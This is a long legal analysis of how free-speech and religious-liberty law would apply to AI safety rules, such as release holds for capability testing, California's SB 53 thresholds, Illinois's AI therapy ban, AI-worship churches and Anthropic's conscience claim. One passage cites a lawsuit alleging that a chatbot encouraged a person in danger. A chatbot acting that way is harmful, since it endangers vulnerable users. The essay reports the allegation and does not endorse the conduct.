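A company has finished a model and wants to sell access to it and publish its weights on 1 March. A federal regulator orders the company to delay both for 90 days while CAISI tests whether the model can break into a well-defended network or help novices grow a virus.

The company would go to court at once for a temporary order, since the 90 days would probably end before an appeals court ruled. A court could still hear the appeal after the hold expired, because judges make an exception for short restraints that are likely to recur. The company would first have to persuade the judge that releasing the model is speech.

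If *Freedman* applied, a fixed deadline after which the company may release its model would help the regulator's case most, because the Court there objected to a delay with no limit. But a firm deadline can let a dangerous model through. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this criticism of a proposal under which CAISI must test models but cannot block them, and developers may release if CAISI runs out of time. The institute points out that the testing requirement would then have force only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

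Drug law once worked in a similar way. From 1938 to 1962, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA had not objected within 60 days, a period the agency could extend. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who kept thalidomide off the American market, did so partly by finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. She was right about the drug, but a regulator that used this method on speech would be imposing the open-ended delay that *Freedman* forbids. The AI regulator should instead have to ask a judge for more time and show what it has found so far. The judge would need to rule within a week or two.

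The regulator also needs evidence to justify the length of the hold. In *Thomas*, Chicago's officials had at most 28 days to decide on a park permit. Ninety days might be reasonable for a trial in which novices attempt laboratory work, but not for a hacking test that takes three weeks. If the regulator can show that filters will deal with the biological risk, it would do better to let the company offer the service once the hacking test is finished and hold back only the weights. If it held everything until the last test was done, the company could argue that the order stopped more speech than necessary.

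Vague criteria would seriously weaken the regulator's case. Under a published rule, a model might fail if it gains control of the test network in more than a stated share of attempts, and a judge could check the result against that number. A rule against "unacceptable" models would let the regulator decide first and find reasons later. The regulator's case would be weaker still if officials had waived the hold for a competitor, or if the record contained complaints about the company's politics or its criticism of the government.

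The order should also leave the company free to speak. A ban on announcing the model, criticising the tests or publishing a paper on how the company trained the model would be a classic prior restraint. A judge would probably strike it down even if they upheld the rest of the order.

If the law provided published tests, a firm deadline and quick access to a judge, the hold on the service would probably survive, and the hold on the weights would have a reasonable chance. If the Secretary could renew the hold at will under a "public interest" standard, both holds would probably fail. If the judge decided that releasing a model is conduct rather than speech, the First Amendment would require none of these safeguards. The company would then have to argue under administrative law that the order was arbitrary, unsupported by evidence or outside the powers Congress gave the regulator.

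## The legal tests for religious exemptions

If a judge rejects a developer's argument that releasing a model is speech, the developer might still object that a rule interferes with its religion. Religious claimants usually seek less than speech claimants do, because they want an exemption that leaves the law in force for everyone else.

Religious objectors have two main routes to an exemption. The Free Exercise Clause of the First Amendment applies to federal, state and local governments, but it offers little protection against a law that treats religious and secular conduct alike. The Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993 (RFRA) offers much more protection, but only against the federal government. Many states have passed their own versions.

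### Smith and the Free Exercise Clause

A private drug rehabilitation organisation in Oregon fired Alfred Smith and Galen Black for taking peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus, at a ceremony of the Native American Church. Possessing peyote was a crime there, and the state refused them unemployment benefits. In *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the state. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that people must obey a neutral and generally applicable law even if it forbids something their religion requires. A state could ban a drug for everyone, though it could not ban a religious act such as bowing to a golden calf. Scalia compared religious objectors to publishers, who must pay the same taxes as other businesses even though taxes make printing more expensive.

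To explain why religious objectors had won some earlier cases, Scalia said that several concerned unemployment benefits, where officials already judged each applicant's reasons individually. In others, he said, the objector had combined religion with a second right, such as free speech or a parent's right to direct a child's education. AI developers might bring such a "hybrid" claim, since they could plead speech and religion together, but lower courts have given the idea little weight. The Sixth Circuit rejected it in 1993. The Ninth Circuit requires the second claim to have a fair probability of success by itself, and a developer who could show that would have little need for the religious claim.

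After *Smith*, a claimant can get strict scrutiny by showing that a law is not neutral or not generally applicable. The clearest case is a law that targets a religion. In *Church of the Lukumi Babalu Aye v. City of Hialeah* (1993), a Santeria church planned to open in a Florida city, and the council responded by banning ritual animal sacrifice. The city said it was protecting public health and preventing cruelty to animals, but it still allowed hunting, pest control and kosher slaughter. The Supreme Court unanimously struck down the ordinances. No AI safety law so far resembles them. A ban on chatbots that give "spiritual" advice, with no similar limit on secular life coaching, would come closer.

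#### Discretionary exceptions

A law can also lose its general applicability if officials may excuse people from it. Philadelphia stopped referring foster children to Catholic Social Services because the agency would not certify same-sex couples as foster parents. The city's contract gave an official "sole discretion" to make exceptions to its rule against discrimination, as SCOTUSblog explains. Every justice sided with the agency in *Fulton v. City of Philadelphia* (2021), and the majority held that the power to make exceptions triggered strict scrutiny even though the city had never used it. Rothschild's *Individualized Exemptions, Vaccine Mandates, and the New Free Exercise Clause* reads the rule as covering any discretion to grant exemptions.

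An AI law could be challenged as not generally applicable if it let a regulator waive a safety test for "good cause". Neither of California's main AI disclosure laws gives officials that power. The attorney general can decide which companies to sue, but if that counted as discretion to grant exemptions, no law would be generally applicable.

#### Comparable secular activity

Fixed exceptions raise a harder question, which the justices left open in *Fulton*, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. The main authority is *Tandon v. Newsom* (2021), a four-page emergency order that the U.S. Supreme Court issued two months before *Fulton*. During the COVID-19 pandemic, California limited gatherings in homes to three households, which stopped some people from holding prayer meetings. Hair salons, shops, cinemas and indoor restaurants could bring more households together. Five justices blocked the limit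 on religious gatherings at home.

The Supreme Court held in *Tandon v. Newsom* (2021) that a law triggers strict scrutiny if it treats "any comparable secular activity more favorably than religious exercise". The state cannot defend such a law by showing that it treats other secular activities just as badly. Courts decide whether two activities are comparable by the risk each poses to the interest the state gives for the law, not by people's reasons for taking part.

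Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, thought religious gatherings in homes should be compared with secular gatherings in homes, which California had limited in the same way. She also cited uncontested expert evidence that people talk for longer in homes than in shops, and that rooms in homes are smaller and less ventilated. Her dissent shows how much the result depends on which activities a judge compares.

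#### Children's religious upbringing

Under *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), a religious claim can trigger strict scrutiny without a comparison to how the government treats secular conduct. A Maryland school district refused to let parents withdraw young children from lessons that used storybooks with LGBTQ characters. Six justices held that the refusal substantially interfered with the children's religious development, and that such interference triggers strict scrutiny even if the policy is neutral and generally applicable.

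It is unclear how far *Mahmoud* extends beyond the classroom. In December 2025 the Supreme Court set aside a decision upholding New York's school vaccine mandate, which has no religious exemption, and told the Second Circuit to reconsider it in light of *Mahmoud*. *Vaccines, Religious Liberty, and the GVR As Doctrinal Signal* (Rothschild 2026) interprets this as a sign that the new rule reaches public health laws, although most lower courts have read *Mahmoud* narrowly. In *Smith*, Scalia had listed compulsory vaccination among the laws that plainly need no religious exemption.

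The justices have since refused two emergency requests for exemptions from school vaccine rules. They refused the first, from New York, on 8 September (U.S. Supreme Court, *No. 26A239*, 2026). On 3 December they turned down James Childs, a father in Maine (Totenberg and Hopz, *Supreme Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds*, 2026). Only Justices Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch would have granted either request. But the Maine order was brief and unsigned, and Childs's lawsuit continues, according to Inquisitr's *Supreme Court denies James Childs' request for religious exemption* (2026). Justices sometimes refuse emergency relief because they want a full argument first, so these orders are weak evidence against Rothschild's reading.

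Even a broad reading of *Mahmoud* would have little effect on rules about how companies test or release models. It would matter more if a public school made children use an AI tutor and gave parents no way to opt out.

### Whether the Supreme Court has revisited Smith

The Supreme Court has narrowed *Smith* but has not overruled it. In *Fulton*, Justices Clarence Thomas, Alito and Gorsuch were ready to overrule it, while Justices Amy Coney Barrett and Brett Kavanaugh were unsure what should replace it. In April 2026 the Court agreed to hear *St. Mary Catholic Parish v. Roy*, about Catholic preschools that Colorado excludes from a publicly funded programme. The schools wanted to consider the sexual orientation and gender identity of children and their parents in admissions, and the Tenth Circuit had upheld the exclusion, according to Religion Clause (2026), a legal blog. The justices took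 two questions about the scope of *Smith* but declined a third, whether to overrule it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Court Has No Interest In Overruling Smith* (2026) concludes that the Court will come no closer to overruling *Smith* than it did in *Fulton*.

One of the two remaining questions is which exceptions defeat general applicability, and it matters a great deal for AI laws. The preschools say that four federal appeals courts and three state supreme courts count any exception that undermines the government's interest in a similar way to the religious conduct. They say that two federal appeals courts and two state high courts look only for unlimited discretion or for exceptions covering the same conduct, as reported in The Daily Signal's *Can Colorado Exclude Catholics From ‘Universal’ Preschool Program*. Colorado let preschools give priority to disabled or low-income children, and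 the Catholic schools argue that it must therefore allow their admissions policy, according to the Free Speech Center's *Supreme Court hears challenge to Catholic preschools' exclusion from Colo.-funded program* (2026).

The Court heard the case on 3 November and had not announced a decision by early December. The justices appeared likely to side with the preschools, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court seems likely to side with Catholic preschools*. NACo (2026), an association of county governments, warns that even a modest loosening of the standard would invite challenges to zoning, employment, tax and health rules. AI laws could easily face similar challenges, since most of them contain exceptions.

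### The Religious Freedom Restoration Act

Congress passed RFRA almost unanimously to reverse the effect of *Smith*. The text in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* bars the federal government from substantially burdening a person's religious exercise "even if the burden results from a rule of general applicability", unless it can justify the burden. A judge therefore doesn't need to look for targeting, discretion or favoured secular activity, and works through four steps instead:

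1. Does the claimant want to do, or refuse to do, something because of a sincere religious belief?
2. Does the government substantially burden that religious exercise?
3. Does applying the burden to this particular person further a compelling interest?
4. Is it the least restrictive means of furthering that interest?

Under the Religious Freedom Restoration Act (RFRA), the claimant has to prove that their religious exercise is sincere and that the government has substantially burdened it. The government then has to prove that the burden serves a compelling interest and is the least restrictive means of doing so. People can raise RFRA as a defence as well as sue under it. It applies to agency actions as well as statutes, so it would cover a Commerce Department order about exporting model weights.

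Courts test whether a belief is sincere, not whether it is true or central to the religion. Companies can also qualify for exemptions. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), excerpted in Oregon State University's *Religious Freedoms*, three closely held corporations objected to paying for certain contraceptives through their employees' health insurance. Alito, writing for the Court, held that the requirement violated RFRA. The burden was clearly substantial because Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft shops, could have owed about $475 million a year in penalties. The government also had a less restrictive option, since it already let religious non-profits opt out while their insurers paid for the contraceptives.

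#### O Centro

*Gonzales v. O Centro Espírita Beneficente União do Vegetal* (2006) is the best model of a successful claim. The claimant was a Christian Spiritist church from Brazil with about 130 members in the United States, who took communion by drinking *hoasca*, a tea containing DMT, a hallucinogen that federal law bans outright. The church sued after customs inspectors seized a shipment. The government accepted that the belief was sincere and that the ban substantially burdened it, so the case depended on the last two steps of the test.

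The government argued that the drug laws work only if nobody gets an exception. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for a unanimous Court, replied that RFRA requires judges to examine the harm from exempting the particular claimant. Congress and federal agencies had let Native Americans use peyote in worship for 35 years, and peyote is in the same legal category as DMT, so the government could not show that the drug laws allowed no exceptions. The trial judge had found the evidence evenly balanced on whether the tea endangered members' health or might reach recreational users, so the government had not met its burden of proof.

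Roberts accepted that uniformity can be a compelling interest. In *United States v. Lee* (1982), the Court refused to excuse an Amish employer from Social Security taxes because the system could not function if people could opt out because of religious objections to how the money was spent. A government relying on *Lee* must explain how exceptions would damage the particular programme.

#### Limits on the act

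RFRA originally applied to the states too. In *City of Boerne v. Flores* (1997), a Texas city refused a permit to enlarge a Catholic church in a historic district, and the archbishop sued under the act. The Supreme Court ruled for the city. It held that Congress may enforce constitutional rights against the states but may not change what those rights mean, as it had tried to do with free exercise. No one can therefore use RFRA to challenge a California or New York AI law.

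Congress can also exempt a new federal law from RFRA, but the law must do so explicitly and refer to RFRA. Khetarpal (2023), in *Permissive Exemptions and Entrenchment*, gives the example of the Equality Act, a civil rights bill with such an exclusion that passed the House but not the Senate. Religious objectors might argue that removing RFRA's protection for one subject is itself hostile to religion. Khetarpal thinks that argument should fail, because a legislature may have ordinary reasons for limiting exemptions, including harm to third parties. That reasoning seems right for an AI safety law, whose purpose is to protect people outside the company.

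### State versions

A lawyer for the Catholic preschools says that more than half the states have passed laws like RFRA, but California, New York and Colorado, which are among the states that matter most for AI, have not. New York's highest court protects religious practice under the state constitution, but it asks only whether the interference is unreasonable and defers heavily to the legislature. California's highest court has never settled whether the state constitution requires more than *Smith* does.

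Illinois enacted its own religious freedom act in 1998, so its Senate Bill 315 is more open to religious claims than the similar laws in California and New York. A developer with a religious objection to an audit could make Illinois meet a test much like the federal one. The developer would normally have to sue in state court, because federal judges cannot order state officials to obey state law. The legislature could respond by excluding AI audits from the act. It made a similar exclusion so that Chicago could move graves to expand O'Hare airport, and the Seventh Circuit rejected a church's challenge to that exclusion in 2007.

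Montana has had its own act since 2021, and Texas since 1999. Minnesota has no statute, but its supreme court reads the state constitution similarly. In 1990 it let Amish drivers put reflective tape and lanterns on their buggies instead of the fluorescent triangle the state required.

### Exemptions and thresholds in current AI laws

A religious developer challenging California's laws would have to show that they are not generally applicable. Its best argument is that the state already excuses secular companies, some through written exemptions and others because they are too small to be covered. No court appears to have applied *Tandon* to an AI law.

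#### AB 2013

The training-data law exempts some security, aircraft and defence systems. The defence and aircraft exemptions don't undermine the state's interest in helping people choose between models, because consumers can't buy the defence systems and passengers don't choose the software that flies their plane. The security exemption is a closer case, since a shop that buys a fraud detector might want to know what data its maker used.

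The law's starting date gives a religious developer a better comparison. The law requires no summary for a chatbot released in 2021 and never substantially updated, although its users have the same reason to want one. California could answer that hardly anyone still uses such a system.

The argument is therefore weak as long as the state relies on consumer choice. It would be stronger if California also said that the summaries help artists find out whether developers used their work, because a developer can copy a painting to train a security system as easily as to train a chatbot. If a court applied strict scrutiny, the law would probably lose, since informing shoppers is hardly an interest of the highest order.

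#### SB 53

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The compute threshold fits the state's interest in preventing catastrophes fairly well, because models trained with more computation have generally been more capable. A challenger could argue that developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation, so some models below the threshold may now be as dangerous as some above it. California would need evidence to answer this, and the law would become vulnerable if the state left the threshold unchanged after computation stopped being a good predictor of danger.

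The revenue threshold is the easiest provision to challenge. If two companies train equally capable models with the same amount of computation, but one earns $600 million a year and the other $400 million, only the first must publish a safety framework. In *Tandon*, the Court compared activities by the risks they pose, and these two models pose the same risk because a terrorist could misuse either one.

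California would probably reply that small companies cannot afford the paperwork. That would explain why the state excuses them, but it would not show that their models are safer. The state presumably let hair salons open for economic reasons too, and the majority in *Tandon* gave those reasons no weight. Pointing out that the threshold also excuses small religious developers would not help California, since a church-run salon could also have opened.

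The state's strongest answer is that "generally applicable" has never meant universal. Scalia's own example was a general tax, and tax laws are full of exceptions. Federal employment discrimination law covers only employers with at least 15 workers. If every size threshold triggered strict scrutiny, a large share of American regulation would be open to religious exemptions. Scalia did cite *Grosjean v. American Press* (1936), which struck down a Louisiana licence tax on newspapers with large circulations. But nearly all of those papers had opposed Senator Huey Long, whose allies passed the tax. Nobody suggests that California set its threshold at $500 million to reach a religious developer.

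Courts have also given states some room to define their interest. Most judges who upheld vaccine mandates with medical exemptions reasoned that the state's aim was public health and that excusing people whom a vaccine would harm serves that aim. California could describe its aim as reducing catastrophic risk at a cost developers can bear. That argument is less convincing, because exempting small companies saves them money but does not reduce the risk.

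A religious challenge to the revenue threshold would probably fail today, mostly because judges would be wary of the consequences of accepting it. Its chances would improve if the Court rules in *St. Mary* that a single category of exception is enough to trigger strict scrutiny. Even then, the developer would have to show that writing a safety framework burdens its religion, and success would excuse only that developer. Under strict scrutiny, California clearly has a compelling interest, but because it already excuses smaller companies, it would find it harder to explain why it could not excuse one more. The legislature could fix this by extending the duty to every developer above the compute threshold.

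### A federal approval requirement under RFRA

A federal approval law would face a stronger religious claim than the state laws do, because RFRA would apply unless Congress excluded it. For example, Congress might require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A church that built such a model to teach its faith might want to publish the weights but believe that asking an official for permission to spread its message is a sin.

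A church might refuse to apply for an AI licence because it believes that applying would disobey God. In *Lovell v. City of Griffin* (1938), a Jehovah's Witness refused to apply for a permit to hand out religious tracts for the same reason, and the Supreme Court ruled for her on free press grounds. The government could question the church's sincerity if the church had applied for similar licences without protest, or had adopted the belief only after failing a safety test.

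The church could also show a substantial burden if releasing the model without approval would bring heavy fines. It would have a weaker case if it objected only that the tests are slow and expensive, because costs alone don't make anyone act against their faith. A delay might be enough if the church believed it had to release the model by a certain date.

At the third step, the government would have to explain the danger of exempting this church's model, not just cite its general interest in preventing AI disasters. That danger might be small if the church had slightly adapted a model that other people could already download. But if the church had a new model with strong hacking abilities, a criminal could download the weights and use them for something other than the church's religious purpose. The government's case would then be far stronger than in *O Centro*, where the main risk was to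 people who chose to drink the tea.

The government has a further argument that it lacked in *O Centro*. Officials could study the tea without the church's help, but they may have no way to judge an unreleased model until they have tested it. They could argue that their compelling interest is in finding out whether the model is dangerous, and that an exemption from testing would defeat it completely. This argument would be much weaker if the regulator let other developers skip the tests, just as the peyote exemption weakened the government's position on hoasca.

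The church would be most likely to win some relief at the fourth step. It objects to asking for permission, so the government could achieve its aim without making the church apply for a license. The church could notify the regulator and hand over the model, and the regulator would test it at public expense. Officials who found a serious danger would then have to ask a judge to block the release. This resembles the procedure that the Supreme Court required for film censors in *Freedman v. Maryland*, so a licensing law with good safeguards for speech would already meet much of what RFRA requires.

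If the church also refused to hand the model over, the government would have no obvious way to learn what it needed to know. I think the government would then win, provided it applied the testing rule consistently and limited it to models with dangerous abilities.

Congress could avoid this inquiry by exempting the approval law from RFRA. The church could then rely only on the Free Exercise Clause, and the details of the law would matter more. If the regulator could waive approval in the "public interest", the church could cite *Fulton* to bring back strict scrutiny.

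## Who could claim a religious exemption from AI rules

No court appears to have decided a religious claim against an AI safety law, and religious-liberty advocates have said little about bringing one. Picciotti-Bayer (2026) wrote in *What happens when AI starts targeting Christians?* that the religious liberty side of AI regulation "remains largely unnamed". Trippie (2026) calls for federal AI standards that protect believers, not exemptions from them, in *AI and the Unforeseen Consequences for Religious Liberty*, published by the America First Policy Institute. Anyone assessing a claimant's chances must therefore reason by analogy, mostly from cases about drugs, prisons, health insurance and jobs.

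### Groups that revere AI

Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had worked on Google's self-driving cars, founded a church called Way of the Future in 2015. Epstein reports in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* that Levandowski told the tax authorities it would focus on worshipping "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". The church dissolved at the end of 2020, according to Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021). Levandowski gave its roughly $170,000 in funds to a civil rights charity. He relaunched the church in 2023, saying a couple of thousand people were involved.

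Fokus' *Anden i maskinen* (2026) lists two newer movements that worship AI, Theta Noir and the Church of Molt. The Church of Molt came out of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. *Prophet bots* (Hyde, 2026) reports that agents there seem to have created their own religion, Crustafarianism. RFRA protects the religious exercise of a "person", so a human follower could claim an exemption but the agents could not.

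For a group that believes it must build a god, training a model is an act of worship, so a law that limits training directly restricts its religious exercise. The group would not have to prove that its scriptures demand a particular model, because RFRA also protects practices that a religion does not compel, as *A Secular Test for a Secular Statute* notes.

#### Whether a belief is religious

The Supreme Court has never defined religion. In *United States v. Seeger* (1965), a case about the military draft, it accepted beliefs that fill the place God has in a traditional believer's life. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), which excused Amish teenagers from high school, it was stricter, and said that Henry David Thoreau's rejection of society would not have qualified because it was philosophical and personal. Lower courts often use three questions that Judge Arlin Adams set out in *Malnak v. Yogi*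 (1979), a case about Transcendental Meditation classes in public schools:

1. Does the belief system address fundamental questions, such as the meaning of life and death?
2. Is it comprehensive, or does it offer only isolated teachings?
3. Does it have outward signs of religion, such as ceremonies, clergy or holidays?

In *AI Regulation and the Risk of Ideological Capture* (Canopy Forum, 2025), the legal scholar Isaac Barnes May applies these questions to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to the related rationalist community. He argues that both have views on humanity's ultimate fate and a shared canon of books. He finds the third question hardest for them, though he compares the effective altruists' pledge to give away a tenth of their income to a tithe. He wants policymakers to treat these groups as they treat churches that lobby on public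 issues, and he doesn't propose exemptions for them.

Many effective altruists would have difficulty claiming a religious exemption, because a claimant has to assert a religious belief and they would deny that they belong to a religion. The court in *Malnak* did call Transcendental Meditation religious over its teachers' objections, but that case was about keeping the classes out of public schools, not about an exemption.

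Claimants who assert a religion can still lose. David Meyers, charged with a marijuana conspiracy, said he was the reverend of a Church of Marijuana with 800 members. The trial judge, using a longer version of Adams's questions, found that the church's beliefs concerned little beyond the plant and that its only ceremony was smoking it. In *United States v. Meyers* (1996), the Tenth Circuit agreed that his beliefs were a philosophy or way of life, not a religion. In *Cavanaugh v. Bartelt* (2016), a Nebraska prisoner asked for the right to practise Pastafarianism, whose followers profess to worship a Flying Spaghetti Monster and treat pirate costume as religious dress. Judge John Gerrard ruled against him because he read the Pastafarian gospel as a parody, written to make a point about science and religion in schools.

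Way of the Future has a better claim than Meyers did, because religions often address subjects like the arrival of a superhuman being. The Church of Molt's claim is weaker because its lobster imagery and punning name would remind a judge of *Cavanaugh*, although a religion that starts as a joke can gain sincere believers.

#### Whether the believer is sincere

Courts judge sincerity largely from conduct. In *United States v. Quaintance* (2010), the founders of a church that revered marijuana as a deity lost because the evidence suggested they were running a drug business. Among other things, they had made a courier a member shortly before he was due to transport a load. A developer's sudden conversion would raise the same suspicion.

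A company's own statements would also count. May's Canopy Forum essay quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as once musing that the most successful founders want to create "something closer to a religion", and that forming a company is the easiest way to do it. By October 2026 he was "very uncomfortable" with people treating AI as a religion, according to Relevant's *Sam Altman Is ‘Very Uncomfortable’ With People Treating AI Like a Religion* (2026). Government lawyers would quote the later remark if OpenAI ever claimed that building AI was an act of faith.

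Even a sincere group must show that the law interferes with its practice. In November 2025 a federal judge in Utah dismissed a suit by the founder of a religious organisation called the Black Flag against President Trump's executive order on American history. Religion Clause reports that the order did not infringe the founder's free exercise rights. People who pray with an existing chatbot would face a similar problem if they challenged a rule about training new ones. A church with $170,000 could not afford to train a model large enough for the state frontier laws to cover, so those laws probably burden no existing AI church.

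### Makers of religious chatbots

Churches that build chatbots are more likely to come under current AI rules. The Redeemed Christian Church of God, a Nigerian Pentecostal church with almost nine million members worldwide, has developed one called Apostle Stephen, according to tportal's *Što se dogodi kada umjetna inteligencija počne govoriti u ime Boga* (2026). A bot like this answers questions about faith, but people also talk to it about grief, marriage and depression.

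Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of 2025 bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The act defines therapy broadly enough to include services that improve a person's mental health, but it exempts peer support, self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy, and religious counselling.

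The wording of the religious exemption leaves the status of chatbots unclear. It covers counselling by clergy, pastoral counsellors and other religious leaders acting within their religious duties, if the counselling is explicitly faith-based and not presented as clinical treatment. A priest who gives a parishioner advice drafted with a chatbot would probably qualify. An app that talks to users with no minister involved probably would not, because the exemption describes counselling by people.

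A church that wanted to run such an app could sue under Illinois's religious freedom act. It could also argue that the state already lets unlicensed clergy counsel people in distress and exempts peer support groups that may give equally poor advice. If officials accepted a bot supervised by a priest but rejected one from a faith without clergy, the church could cite *Catholic Charities Bureau v. Wisconsin* (2025). There the Supreme Court unanimously held that Wisconsin could not make a tax exemption depend on whether a charity preached or served only members of its own faith.

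Illinois would answer that a human counsellor can notice when a person is in danger, whereas a chatbot may encourage them, as the complaint in *Garcia* alleged. Excusing a pastor does not undermine that concern the way excusing another company's chatbot would. The state could add that the church can stay outside the act by limiting its bot to prayer and doctrine and sending users in distress to a minister. A church that believed its duty to comfort the suffering extended to the bot would have the strongest reply, but it would need to show why a minister could not comfort them instead.

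Duties short of a ban are easier to defend. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users who might be misled that they are talking to a machine, and to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. The law has no religious exemption, but the duty to disclose would rarely burden anyone's faith, because few churches require believers to think a chatbot is a person.

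Legislators who want to avoid these disputes can write a wider exemption, but one for religious chatbots alone might be unconstitutional. In *Texas Monthly v. Bullock* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a sales tax exemption that only religious periodicals received, because it amounted to state support for religion. Illinois's law is safer on this point because it also exempts secular peer support and self-help materials. A secular company cannot claim the religious exemption just because its product talks about God. OpenAI, for example, could not use it as a defense against the Florida pastor who is suing over ChatGPT's medical advice.

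### Companies with religious owners

In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby*, the Supreme Court reasoned that protecting the religious liberty of a closely held company protects the people who own and run it. The owners' sincerity was easy to accept because they closed their shops on Sundays, which lost them millions of dollars a year in sales. A family-owned AI developer could make a similar claim if, for example, a federal rule required its chatbot to refer teenagers to counselling services that its owners considered sinful.

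A developer's claim would concern complicity in what other people do. In *Conscience and Complicity*, Sepinwall contrasts Hobby Lobby's objection with that of a conscientious objector who refuses to fight. The company objected to paying for insurance that employees might use in ways it thought wrong. She considers this idea of complicity far broader than the one in legal doctrine or moral theory, but the Court accepted it, so a developer could rely on it under RFRA.

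Religious exemptions would be hard to apply to the duties in most AI safety proposals. Hardly any religion forbids testing a model for hacking skills or protecting its weights from theft. The owners of a large developer are also unlikely to share a faith. In *Hobby Lobby*, the Supreme Court thought it improbable that unrelated shareholders, including institutional investors, would agree to run a company under the same religious beliefs.

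#### Anthropic and corporate conscience

May (2026), in *Conscientious Objection and Anthropic*, argues that the Religious Freedom Restoration Act (RFRA) could protect Anthropic in its dispute with the Defense Department over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. May starts from chief executive Dario Amodei's statement that the company could not "in good conscience" accept the department's terms. May also cites a brief in which Catholic theologians argued that autonomous weapons do not meet the moral conditions for fighting a just war.

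May relies on the draft cases to show that conscience can count as religious without belief in a god. In *Welsh v. United States* (1970), the claimant had crossed out the word "religious" on his draft form and still won. May also compares Anthropic to the Jehovah's Witness in *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981), who quit a factory job rather than make tank turrets. The Supreme Court protected him even though other Witnesses saw nothing wrong with the work.

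Anthropic's objection is partial, because the company has said it might accept autonomous weapons once they are reliable enough. In *Gillette v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to exempt men who objected to the Vietnam War but not to all wars. May replies that RFRA has no such limit, and that moralists have long drawn such distinctions. In 1944, for instance, the Jesuit John Ford defended precision bombing but condemned the bombing of whole cities.

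May answers the inconsistency objection well, but other difficulties are more serious. *Seeger* and *Welsh* interpreted the military draft statute, and only four justices joined the main opinion in *Welsh*. Anthropic would also have to call its objection religious, which May concedes might make it look odd or even cult-like. The company has outside investors and has filed to sell shares to the public, so it is a poor match for Hobby Lobby. The government does not burden anyone's religion by buying from another supplier, so Anthropic could use the claim only against the penalties the government imposed on it.

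May's conclusion that the religious claim is as strong as any speech claim seems too generous, because Judge Lin had written evidence of retaliation for speech and there is no comparable evidence about religion. May's theory would protect a company that refuses to build something dangerous, but a developer resisting a safety law usually wants to build or release a model that the government considers dangerous, so it would need a different belief to support its claim.

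### Believers who object to AI

The religious claims about AI that have succeeded so far came from employees who wanted to avoid using it. Erin Maus, a software engineer in North Carolina and a Unitarian Universalist, told her employer that her beliefs conflicted with AI for environmental and ethical reasons. She consulted an employment lawyer and her local minister before making the request, according to Religion Clause's *Will Next Battles for Religious Accommodation Be Objections To AI?* (2026). Her employer granted it in May 2026.

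Her example inspired David Durman, who edits grant applications at the University of Kentucky and has been a humanist for about 30 years. He thinks that handing judgment to a machine weakens a person's ability to act morally. The university had not required him to use AI, but he expected that it might. It approved his request for an exemption on 25 September, though he may still have to attend meetings involving AI and work with colleagues who use it (Mollman, 2026, *Can you get a religious exemption from using AI at work?*).

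Employees' requests for religious exemptions rest on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which requires employers to accommodate religious practice unless that would cause undue hardship. In *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), the Supreme Court defined undue hardship as substantial increased costs for the particular business. Workers with unusual beliefs can win. In 2015 a federal jury awarded more than half a million dollars to a coal company worker who feared that a hand scanner would give him the biblical "mark of the beast", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Religious Objections at Work Emerge as New Employer Concern* (2026). The Fourth Circuit affirmed the verdict.

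Title VII does not protect purely political or social opinions, and the hardship test gives employers considerable room to refuse accommodations. In *Handling Religious Objections To AI Use*, Solowey, Steinberg and Evans (2026) give the example of a paralegal who would take four times as long to summarise company filings without AI. They advise employers to quantify such losses and to review each accommodation as the technology changes. They also suggest asking employees who used AI to write their requests about the apparent contradiction.

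Nugent (2026) points out in *The right to not use AI at work* that neither Maus's nor Durman's case sets a legal precedent, because their employers agreed without a court ruling. More importantly for developers, Title VII binds employers and gives nobody a defence against a safety law. Maus and Durman also want less AI, so their aims conflict with those of a developer citing their cases to justify releasing more.

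The same objections could instead create obligations for AI companies, whose engineers may have religious reasons for refusing a project. Whittney Barth, a law professor at Emory University, wants to go further and protect people who develop AI even when their conscientious objections are not religious. In an interview for *What happens when AI clashes with religious belief?* (Van Witsen, 2026), she compared her proposal to the laws that let doctors and nurses decline procedures they consider immoral. Congress has not adopted the idea.

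### What a successful claimant would get

RFRA protects a person from a particular burden, so a judge who finds a violation lifts that burden for the claimant and leaves the rule in place. After the Supreme Court let the church in *O Centro* keep drinking its DMT tea, DMT remained illegal for everyone else, and an Oregon church that used the same tea had to bring its own suit. Osmonbekov (2026), in *As bosses push workers to use AI*, quotes Durman making a similar point about his workplace: "My exemption doesn't apply to other employees".

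A court can also attach conditions to an exemption. The order in *O Centro* made the church import the tea under federal permits, keep it under church authorities' control, and warn members who were especially vulnerable to its effects. A judge who excused an AI church from a release rule might also require it to secure the weights and give only its members access.

A court order granting a religious exemption would be of little use to a frontier developer. Suppose a company with devout owners trained a model and persuaded a judge that its faith required it to offer the model for worship without a licence. The judge could allow that use and still require a licence when the company sold the same model to banks and hospitals. Its competitors would still need licences too, so the regulator would lose control over only one use of one model. But if the company's faith required it to publish the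 weights for everyone, the judge could not confine the exemption to believers.
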